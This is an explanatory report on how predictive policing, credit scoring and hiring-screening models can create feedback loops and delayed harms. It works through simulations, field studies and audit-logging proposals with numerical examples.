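At x = 0.5, A's share of new balls is 47.6 percent, which is also its true share of crime. But those new balls pull x below one half, so A gets fewer patrols and its share of new balls falls below 47.6 percent. When x reaches 0.476, A's share of new balls is only 45.2 percent. This share is always smaller than x, so x keeps falling towards zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B, even though B has only slightly more crime.

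That result describes the very long run. If each area starts with 10 balls and luck favours neither, A's share would take about 37 years of daily patrols to fall from 50 to 40 percent. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime.

The loop runs faster if the crime rates differ more or if old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated both effects using the Oakland data, giving each record a 1 percent chance of being dropped each day. By the survey-based estimate, the two busiest districts had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should have received 57 percent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to nearly 100 percent.

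A third district, chosen at random, had seven incidents on record, compared with 609 in the busiest. Yet its estimated drug use was 2.36 incidents a day, nearly two-thirds of the busiest district's figure. Officers who followed the records would hardly ever have gone there, so they would have missed most of this drug use.

### When residents report crimes as well

Real systems also use crimes that residents report, and those enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight that the model gives to crimes discovered by patrols, and 1 − w the weight it gives to reported crimes. Suppose residents report crimes at the true rates. If λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the average weight added to the records each day is:

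from A: (1 − w)λ_A + wxλ_A

from B: (1 − w)λ_B + w(1 − x)λ_B

The process settles when A's share of the new weight equals its existing share, x. This condition gives a quadratic equation:

w(λ_B − λ_A)x² − [w(λ_B − λ_A) + (1 − w)(λ_A + λ_B)]x + (1 − w)λ_A = 0

With rates of 10 and 11 percent and w = 0.5, the equation becomes 0.005x² − 0.11x + 0.05 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.464. The table gives the solution for other weights.

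| Weight of patrol discoveries | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% (correct) |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% |
| 0.99 | about 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reported crimes weaken the loop without removing it. The table supports this and shows how much the loop weakens. When reported crimes and crimes found by patrols have equal weight, the error is just over one percentage point. For the two busiest Oakland districts, the same formula and weights give the first district 60 percent of patrols, when its correct share is 57 percent. Patrols abandon an area completely only if the data consist entirely of crimes that patrols find.

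The risk that predictions confirm themselves depends heavily on the type of crime. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts themselves, whereas police mostly learn of drug possession when an officer is there to see it.

### Discounting what patrols were bound to find

Suppose an officer goes to area A on 90 days out of 100 and to area B on the other 10, and finds a crime on a tenth of visits to either. That produces nine discoveries in A and one in B. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each discovery with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would go to that area. On average, this keeps 10 percent of the nine discoveries in A and 90 percent of the one in B, or 0.9 from each area.

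The same thing happens at any value of x. The expected number of discoveries kept each day is xλ_A(1 − x) in A and (1 − x)λ_B·x in B. Since x(1 − x) appears in both, their ratio is λ_A/λ_B, the true ratio of the crime rates. Survey statisticians often make an equivalent correction by weighting observations instead of discarding some. They would divide the nine discoveries by 0.9 and the one by 0.1, which gives 10 for each area. Reported crimes need no discount if they do not depend on where the patrols go.

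The correction affects only the software's inputs, so a police force could apply it without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 one-year simulations. Without the correction, the share of patrols sent to each district varied wildly between simulations and did not approach the right figure. With it, the share fluctuated a lot, but around the right figure.

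To use this correction in practice, a force would also have to send some patrols to squares with lower forecasts. The simulated officer chose an area at random, with odds set by the forecast. Real software usually lists a fixed number of squares with the highest forecasts, so a square's chance of a directed patrol is either one or zero. With those chances, the correction would discard every discovery made in the listed squares, and there would be no discoveries from other squares to replace them.

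The correction also assumes that officers and residents detect crime equally well everywhere. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions but cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

### Victims who do not call the police

A police force that uses only reported crimes avoids the loop in the urn model, but its predictions still depend on who calls the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this with survey data on crime victims in Bogotá. They generated artificial crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted some to match how often victims there reported them. Forecasts based on the remaining crimes shifted hotspots from areas with high crime but low reporting to areas where people reported more.

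Patrols did not feed back into these data, so the error came entirely from the reports. Reporting error can be larger than the error from a loop. In the two-area example, if victims in B report only half as often as victims in A, the reported rates are 10 percent in A and 5.5 percent in B. A then receives 65 percent of patrols, although it has only 47.6 percent of the crime. A loop in which discoveries had a weight of 0.5 shifted A's share of patrols by only about one point.

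### Comparing methods in Baltimore

None of these simulations shows whether the software is worse than what the police would otherwise do. One common alternative is hot spots policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the densest clusters. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares hot spots policing with PredPol's algorithm using real crime records from Baltimore, Maryland.

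The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019. A crime had a 50 percent chance of detection if one officer was in the neighbourhood, 75 percent if there were two, and so on. Each day's detected crimes were added to the data for the next forecast. The forecasts for hot spots policing used kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a small hill on the map for each crime and adds up the hills. One version used a month of records and another used a year.

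The eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether the data included reported crimes, and the crimes covered (all crimes or only aggravated assaults). Semsar and colleagues ran each setting 20 times. The table shows the number of settings in which inequality grew over time.

| Method | Patrols became less evenly spread among neighbourhoods | Gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police relative to crime widened |
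|---|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 | 6 |
| KDE, one month of records | 6 | 4 |
| KDE, one year of records | 3 | 6 |

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings, and PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six. Its advantage shrank over time, and on the last day KDE with a year of records detected the largest share of crimes in six settings. An audit after a few weeks could therefore favour a different method than an audit after a year.

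The direction of the racial gap depended on which crimes PredPol used as data. Patrols tended to move towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Some gaps narrowed for a while because patrols that had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods were shifting towards the other's. Those gaps could later widen again in the opposite direction.

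The records covered real crimes, so crime itself also changed over the 300 days. None of the eight settings switched the feedback off, so it is hard to tell how much of each trend came from the loop. The simulation also treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, ignored deterrence, and, when it included reports, gave every crime the same 40 percent chance of being reported. These limits matter less for the comparison between methods, since all of them were tested on the same crimes.

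### Evidence from Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department used the algorithm on real patrols in a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers in three divisions received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random each day, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

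In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and adjusted the counts for the unequal numbers of days. The table combines their adjusted counts of arrests of Black, Latino and white people in the three divisions.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
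| Black share of those arrests | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White share | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share inside the boxes | 49% | 56% |
| Recorded crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests per 100 recorded crimes inside the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Across whole divisions, the racial make-up of arrests was almost the same. Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled on the algorithm's days, and the Black share was seven percentage points higher. Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant racial difference there either, but the arrest counts are small, and a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from two points lower to 17 points higher. The trial is good evidence against a large racial shift in total arrests, but weak evidence about arrests inside the boxes.

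Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as much recorded crime. This explanation is plausible for crimes that victims mostly report. However, the count included every type of recorded crime, and a patrol that discovers crimes raises both the count and the number of arrests. The ratio of arrests to recorded crimes could therefore be the same with or without a feedback loop.

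The trial also could not detect a loop. Each day was randomly assigned a map produced by either the algorithm or an analyst, but all days contributed to the same records. If Monday's patrols distorted the data, the distortion could affect Tuesday's map, whichever type it was. Semsar and colleagues add that the study did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use.

Brantingham and colleagues compared predictive policing software with human analysts, whose choices might also be biased. They accept that their results cannot show whether arrests were biased in the first place. They also warn against assuming the same result for software that uses data on arrests or on crimes that police can choose to pursue. They disclosed in the published version that two of them were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

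### Boxes that officers never received

Better evidence on how patrols change the records comes from a large American police force that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019, the force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that determined its daytime boxes. The software continued to produce the old list in the background, but officers received only the new one. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used this change to compare boxes that officers received with boxes that the old formula had chosen but officers never saw, after allowing for each box's crime history and for boxes that appeared on both lists.

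| Incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.78 |

Serious crime fell by roughly 30 percent, although the 95 percent interval only just excludes zero. The evidence for a rise in traffic incidents is even weaker, since it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Calls about shots fired rose significantly. Jabri suggests that officers may have heard shots themselves, or that residents were more willing to call when police were nearby.

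These effects would push later forecasts in different directions. Fewer recorded serious crimes would lower a box's forecast and tend to send patrols elsewhere, the opposite of what happens in the urn. More calls about shots fired would raise the forecast, because PredPol used those calls as an input. It did not use traffic incidents, so they could not sustain a loop in that force, but they could in a force that used them for its forecasts. In the boxes and the squares around them, arrests of white people for serious violence also fell, while arrests of Black people for serious violence did not.

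Jabri's study shows that, in actual use, patrols change what enters the records. It does not trace how those changes altered later boxes, which is the other half of the feedback loop. That half follows from PredPol's formula, but its size is unknown. The force also kept no data on where its cars went, so the estimates describe the effect of giving officers a box, whether or not they patrolled it.

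### What an auditor would have to log

Crime totals alone cannot reveal a feedback loop. Suppose a force randomly withholds half of its highest-ranked boxes, and an auditor counts what happens in each half.

| Per 10,000 boxes | Sent to officers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that residents reported | 80 | 100 |
| Crimes that officers discovered | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 110 |

The totals are equal, but patrols have apparently prevented 20 reported crimes and added 20 discoveries. An auditor who saw only the totals would conclude that patrols had no effect on the records. To separate the two effects, and then find out whether they influence later patrols, the force would need to log:

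- the forecast for every square and shift, including squares that did not make the list;
- how it chose which squares to patrol, with the probability for each square if chance played a part;
- where officers actually went and for how long;
- whether each crime came from a resident's report or an officer's discovery;
- which crimes went into each forecast, and which version of the software produced it.

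Los Angeles had part of the third item because officers in the trial used their in-car computers to record when they entered and left a box. Jabri's comparison relied on the first item because it used the boxes that officers never received.

With these logs, the auditor can recalculate later forecasts without the officers' discoveries. If almost the same squares rank highest, the patrols have changed the records but have had little influence on where officers go next. If many of the patrolled squares no longer rank highest, the discoveries were keeping them there, which confirms the feedback loop. The auditor should run the same check on residents' calls, since Jabri's results suggest that patrols can change those too.

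The logs cannot show how many victims never call the police. The auditor can only estimate that number from a survey of victims in each area, like the one Akpinar and colleagues used for Bogotá. Lum and Isaac had to work from a national survey because no representative record of crime in Oakland's neighbourhoods existed.

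## Can a decision rule that looks fair today do harm later?

A loan changes the borrower's own situation, whereas a police patrol changes what is recorded about a neighbourhood. A borrower who repays gets a better credit record, but one who defaults can end up worse off than if the lender had refused the loan. So a lender that approves the same share of two groups can still lower one group's credit scores.

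### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. In their model, each applicant's credit score determines the chance p of repaying. In their main example, repayment adds 75 points to the score and default removes 150, so the average change for an approved borrower is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

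This is positive when p is more than two-thirds. But if Calder Credit earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, it breaks even when p is 80 percent.

| Chance of repaying | Average change in the borrower's score | Calder's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +$500 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −$250 |
| 60% | −15 | −$1,000 |

When an applicant's chance of repaying is between two-thirds and 80 percent, a loan helps the average borrower but loses Calder money on average, so refusing these applicants protects only Calder. Below two-thirds, a loan hurts both sides on average. If a public guarantee covered half of Calder's loss on each default, its break-even point would also fall to two-thirds, and the same loans would benefit both sides on average. Some borrowers would still be harmed. Of four borrowers with a 75 percent chance of repaying, about three gain 75 points and one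 loses 150.

Liu and colleagues assume that the credit score at which a lender breaks even on a loan is higher than the score at which a borrower can expect neither a gain nor a loss in score. A lender that only maximises profit then never lowers a group's average score, because everyone it approves can expect their score to rise. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary loans, where a default costs the lender the money it lent and a repayment earns only interest. It would fail for a lender whose fees make even likely defaulters profitable.

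### Where a fairness rule lands on the outcome curve

Suppose 100 Black people apply to Calder, in five groups of 20 whose chances of repaying are 90, 75, 50, 40 and 30 percent. Calder approves the safest applicants first.

| Share approved | Average score change across all 100 people | Calder's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | +$10,000 |
| 40% | +14.3 | +$5,000 |
| 60% | +6.8 | −$25,000 |
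| 80% | −5.3 | −$65,000 |
| 100% | −21.8 | −$115,000 |

The first two columns show the outcome curve, as Liu and colleagues call it. Without a fairness rule, Calder would approve 20 percent of the group. If it approves between 20 and 50 percent, the group's average score rises more than it would without the rule. From 50 to about 71 percent, the average still rises, but by less than it would without the rule. At about 71 percent the average doesn't change, and above that it falls.

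Calder's position on this curve under a fairness rule depends on the white applicants too. Suppose that 80 percent of them have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 60 percent chance. Calder must either approve both groups at the same rate or give them the same true positive rate (the share of would-be repayers who get a loan). Under either rule, it picks the common rate that earns the most. The table shows the results for the 100 Black applicants.

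| Rule | With 900 white applicants | With 100 white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20% approved, +10.5 points | 20% approved, +10.5 points |
| Equal selection rates | 80% approved, −5.3 points | 40% approved, +14.3 points |
| Equal true positive rates | 76% approved, −2.6 points | 40% approved, +14.3 points |

When white applicants outnumber Black applicants nine to one, Calder would lose more by rejecting white applicants than by making bad loans to Black applicants, so it raises the Black approval rate until the two groups' rates match. When the groups are the same size, Calder loses less if it also cuts white approvals, and Black applicants end up at the best point in the table. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, and that the danger of over-lending is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small.

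Requiring equal true positive rates can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30 of 100 Black applicants each have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the other 70 each have a 10 percent chance. Of 100 white applicants, 50 each have a 90 percent chance and the other 50 each have a 70 percent chance. Calder would approve 30 Black and 50 white applicants, which gives loans to 80 percent of the Black applicants who would repay but only 56 percent of the white ones. The most profitable way to equalise these rates is to approve 21 Black applicants instead of 30.

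To test the theory, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with real repayment rates by race. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, requiring equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black people, while requiring equal true positive rates did not and gave about the same result as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, neither fairness rule lowered the average. At that ratio, a lender needs a 91 percent chance of repayment to break even, so it lends cautiously to everyone and refuses many more people who would gain from a loan.

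The 75-point gain and 150-point loss were assumptions, so the simulation shows that the harm is possible, but not how common it is. The model also leaves a refused applicant's score unchanged, although being refused may force someone to borrow at a worse rate. If the lender's scores understate how well Black applicants repay, the lender approves too few of them, and a fairness rule helps in more cases.

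### When lending more also pays the lender

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied what happens when the same applicants apply again. Suppose someone with a 78 percent chance of repaying applies to Calder, which loses $100 on such a loan on average. If the borrower repays, their score rises. Suppose their chance of repaying the next loan is then 88 percent, and that loan earns Calder $400 on average. If the borrower defaults, Calder refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The second round is therefore worth 0.78 × $400, or $312. If Calder had refused the first loan, the second round would have been worth nothing, because the applicant would have returned with the same score.

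The paper proves that if repaying a first loan makes borderline borrowers profitable, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could have chosen a fairer policy that costs it no more once applicants return. The result is simplest when fairness means improving outcomes for the worse-off group. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also turn away people from the better-off group, and its gains have to outweigh the loss from doing so. In simulations with the 2003 credit scores, a fairer policy beat those with the smallest fairness weights in every case shown.

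This comparison counts only the lender's costs on the changed population, so it leaves out the $100 lost in the first round. It also assumes that the borrower takes out the profitable second loan with the same lender.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's results can improve because borrowers have become worse off. If the lender measures success by accuracy, a borderline borrower who defaults and drops to a very low score becomes easier to classify, because refusing that person is now clearly correct. Higher accuracy after a policy change therefore doesn't show that the policy helped anyone.

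### Models that change what they predict

In performative prediction, using a model changes the distribution of what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the idea its mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution, D(θ), depends on the model in use, and the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

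PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers whom its model rates as risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. If the model predicts a default rate q for a group, the actual rate is 0.16 + 0.2q. A model trained on data from before the bank used any predictions predicts 16 percent, and once the bank sets interest rates using that prediction, 19.2 percent default. The bank retrains on the new data, the model predicts 19.2 percent, and 19.8 percent default. Further retraining brings both figures to 20 percent, where they stay.

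The model that predicts a 20 percent default rate is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data its own use produces. It is also perfectly calibrated, so it would pass an audit that compared predictions with outcomes. But without the extra interest, only 16 percent of borrowers would have defaulted.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. For squared error, the risk in this example is 0.16 − 0.12q + 0.6q², which is smallest at q = 10 percent. That prediction is too low, because 18 percent default, but it leads to lower interest rates, which make repayment more common and so easier to predict. For a group that starts from a much higher default rate, minimizing the risk instead produces a prediction that is too high, which raises interest rates and makes borrowers more likely to default.

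| Actual default rate | Stable prediction | Defaults under it | Optimal prediction | Defaults under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 + 0.2q | 20% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.60 + 0.2q | 75% | 75% | 83% | 77% |

In the second row, the optimal model reduces its error by causing more people to default. "Optimal" here means only that the model minimises the loss function the bank chose.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example the ratio is 0.2, so a few rounds were enough.

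If a model too strongly affects the outcomes it predicts, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest road and sends so many drivers there that it jams, making the prediction wrong. An app that kept retraining could send everyone back and forth between two roads.

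The same survey notes that stability is much easier to check than optimality. An auditor can retrain the model on current data and see whether it changes, but confirming that it is optimal would require knowing how every alternative would affect the data. Under Perdomo and colleagues' conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when the model's effect on the data is weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that, in general, a stable model can be far from optimal.

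### Fair in training, unfair in use

The measures in an audit report can also change once people act on a model. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. Among low-income applicants, 30 percent would buy a home without the loan and 81 percent with it. Lenders approve 30 percent of these applicants, so about 45 percent become homeowners. The model therefore predicts that a low-income applicant will not become a homeowner, which is right 55 percent of the time for both men and women.

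Suppose lenders use the model to find people who need help, and raise the approval rate for low-income applicants of one sex from 30 to 80 percent. In this example, 71 percent of them now become homeowners, so the prediction that they won't is right only 29 percent of the time, while for the other sex it is still right 55 percent of the time. The model no longer has equal predictive values, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed. Error rates can shift in the same way. Selection rates stay the same as long as the same kinds of people apply, because they are calculated from the model's own output.

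The measure got worse because the loans worked. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend comparing predictions with what would have happened without the intervention. By that standard, the prediction is right for 70 percent of low-income applicants of either sex, both before and after the change. Nobody observes what an approved applicant would have done without the loan, so an auditor has to estimate it, preferably from cases where loans were assigned at random.

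A model's accuracy, when measured after launch, can be misleadingly low or high. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will be readmitted so that staff can prevent it, and each readmission they prevent makes the model look wrong. The other predicts death, and it looks right if doctors withdraw treatment because of a high score and the patient then dies.

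### People who stop applying

A lender's decisions can also change who applies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market in which higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers, leaving the lender with riskier ones. In the lending simulator from *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), members of a group that lenders often refuse gradually give up applying.

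Palit and colleagues compared lending policies trained for equal true positive rates with policies trained for equal average wealth. Under equal true positive rates, between 15 and 26 percent of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The equal-wealth policies served nearly everyone, and one version closed the wealth gap while keeping two-thirds of the maximum profit.

This seems to contradict the warning about over-lending because the two models treat default differently. In the simulator, borrowers who default lose no wealth, so generous lending can't hurt them directly. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a default harms a borrower twice as much as a repayment helps. The right policy therefore depends heavily on how default affects people in practice, which neither study measured.

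Selective labels are also a problem, because a lender that retrains sees repayment only from people it approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* tests a remedy in a simulation based on the same 2003 credit scores. The lender assumes that people with similar scores repay at similar rates, and uses this to set a range of possible repayment rates for those it refused. It then trains the model against the worst case within that range. Over 400 rounds, the average width of the range fell to about 8 percentage points, and the resulting models came closer to the stable model than those from any other method without access to every outcome. The lender still has to know how quickly repayment rates can change with the score. It can't learn this from records of approved borrowers alone, but a small number of random approvals can help it make an estimate.

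### How much of this comes from real decisions?

Nearly all of these results come from theory or simulation. The credit studies use real scores and repayment rates at most, and they assume how borrowers respond. None of them followed real borrowers after a lender changed its rule. Palit and colleagues explain that such evidence is hard to get because ordinary credit datasets cover only one approval rule, and a live experiment might mean using rules that the lender expects to harm people.

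In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) simulated policies that assign unemployed people to job programmes according to their predicted risk of long-term unemployment. They used Swiss data from 2003 on roughly 100,000 unemployed people, including the outcomes of six kinds of programme. In these data, the rate of long-term unemployment was 43.6 percent among women and 39.7 percent among men.

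Requiring the predictions to have equal selection rates or equal true positive rates made the programmes less effective at reducing long-term unemployment and at closing the gap between women and men. This is probably because women faced the higher risk, so equalising the predictions moved help away from them. The simulation also didn't support the claim that giving up on the highest-risk people, as Austria's employment service had proposed, is more efficient than putting them first. Predicting how much each person would benefit from a programme worked better than predicting risk.

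The people and programme outcomes were real, but no employment office used the simulated policies. The estimates therefore depend on the programmes working as well for the newly chosen people as for similar people in the records. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) has the same limitation because it uses the records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012 but simulates who gets training and how that changes the data.

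### What a repeated audit should track

An audit at launch can measure approval rates and, from old files, error rates. It can't show how the loans will affect borrowers or whether people will stop applying. Suppose 1,000 Black people apply to Calder in its first year and it approves 400. Two years later, only 500 apply and it approves 250. The approval rate has risen from 40 to 50 percent, but 150 fewer people got a loan. To notice this, an auditor needs the same records for each group every year.

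| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Applications, approvals and the number of loans | People who have given up applying |
| Credit scores of approved borrowers over the next two years | Loans that leave borrowers worse off |
| Credit scores and other borrowing of refused applicants | The cost of being refused |
| Interest rates, and defaults at each rate | Defaults that the price of the loan helped to cause |
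| Repayment by a few applicants approved at random below the threshold | Refusals that are no longer justified |
| The model version and threshold behind each decision | Which change came before a new gap |

A trend in these figures doesn't prove that the model caused it. Liu and colleagues note that over long periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's choices. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing applicants just above Calder's threshold with those just below it, since a recession would affect both. With an 80 percent threshold and Liu and colleagues' figures, the scores of barely approved borrowers should rise by about 30 points on average compared with those of applicants barely refused. If their scores fall relative to that group's, Calder is lending to people whom its loans harm, even if its approval rates are equal.

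The comparison takes time. In the 2003 credit data, a default meant falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within 18 to 24 months. An auditor who checked the loans after six months would miss many defaults and overestimate how well the loans turned out for borrowers.

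## What happens when many employers use the same screening model?

A job applicant rejected by one employer may gain little by applying to another that uses the same screening model. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil describes how one employer after another turned down Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

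Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. By May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one company, HireVue. For years, research on the effects of monoculture was mostly theoretical because outsiders could not track an applicant across employers.

### Four million applications and one vendor

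*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants using online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not veto the findings.

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as attention, generosity and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a position, pymetrics compares the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role, chosen by the employer, with those of random people in its database. The model learns to tell the two groups apart, so a high score means an applicant plays like the current staff. pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

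On average, the models recommended 58.2 percent of applicants. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter considers. The study counts the other 41.8 percent as rejected, which is reasonable because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications. The researchers had no data on who was hired or how well anyone did the job, so they could not test whether the games predict performance.

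### How pooling hid the disparities

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants were 0.90 and 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of pymetrics for New York City's law on hiring algorithms, also pooled applications across jobs and employers. It reported ratios of about 0.92 for both groups and concluded that pymetrics passed.

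US guidelines apply the rule job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications sent to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
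| People who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

When researchers run hundreds of tests, some gaps will look significant by chance. The study used a stricter cutoff designed to keep the expected share of false alarms to 5 percent. Without that cutoff, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants and 75 on Asian applicants.

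A simple example with two jobs shows how pooling can hide a gap.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 54 of 100 (54%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.56 |
| Both jobs together | 234 of 400 (58.5%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.90 |

The finance model recommends white applicants almost twice as often, but combining its results with those for the warehouse job narrows the gap enough for the pooled ratio to pass. If 380 of the 400 Black applicants had applied for the warehouse job and only 20 for the finance job, with each job's recommendation rates unchanged, the pooled rate would be 58.5 percent for both groups. Gaps can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends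 Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

Dilution probably explains most of what happened at pymetrics. Only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. The 11,513 missing recommendations equal 7.5 percent of all Black applications. Adding them would raise the overall Black rate from 52.5 to about 60 percent, slightly above the white rate, which suggests that the two groups did about equally well in the remaining positions. (The 11,513 may be somewhat too high, because the most selected group in a position sometimes owes its lead partly to luck.)

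Grouping positions by occupation hid adverse impact almost as well as pooling all positions. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Splitting applicants by both race and sex revealed more adverse impact. Black women sent 44 percent of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and Black men sent 35 percent of theirs to positions with adverse impact on Black men. These tests use a more demanding benchmark because they compare each group with the combination of race and sex that had the highest selection rate.

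About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues left out those people and any position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so they expect their totals to be too low. The percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so US law would not cover some of the positions.

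### What causes the gaps?

Nobody knows yet why the models' results differ by race. The games don't collect information about race, the models aren't given names, and pymetrics says it adjusts each model to avoid adverse impact before using it. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may play it more cautiously than someone who has never gone without a meal. Bana also suspected the training data, because a model built to select people who resemble the current staff may reproduce that workforce's lack of diversity.

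Bana stressed that the paper contains no causal evidence. Jurafsky, another of the researchers, said in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that the cause is still unknown. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

### Rejected everywhere

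Systemic rejection means that an applicant is rejected everywhere they applied. Some of it happens by chance. If each position rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, independently of the others, about 3 percent (0.418⁴) of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. In the pymetrics data, 10 percent were.

| Positions applied to | People | Rejected everywhere | Expected at a uniform 41.8% |
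|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% |

The uniform rate makes the excess look larger than it is, because some positions reject many more people than others. Suppose half the applicants apply to four positions that each reject 60 percent, and the other half to four that each reject 23.6 percent. The average is still 41.8 percent, but 6.6 percent of people are rejected everywhere, even though every decision is independent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated their baseline from the actual rejection rate of each position. For someone who applied to positions A, B and C, the baseline is the chance that three random applicants, one to each position, would all be rejected. Systemic rejection still exceeded this baseline for every number of applications.

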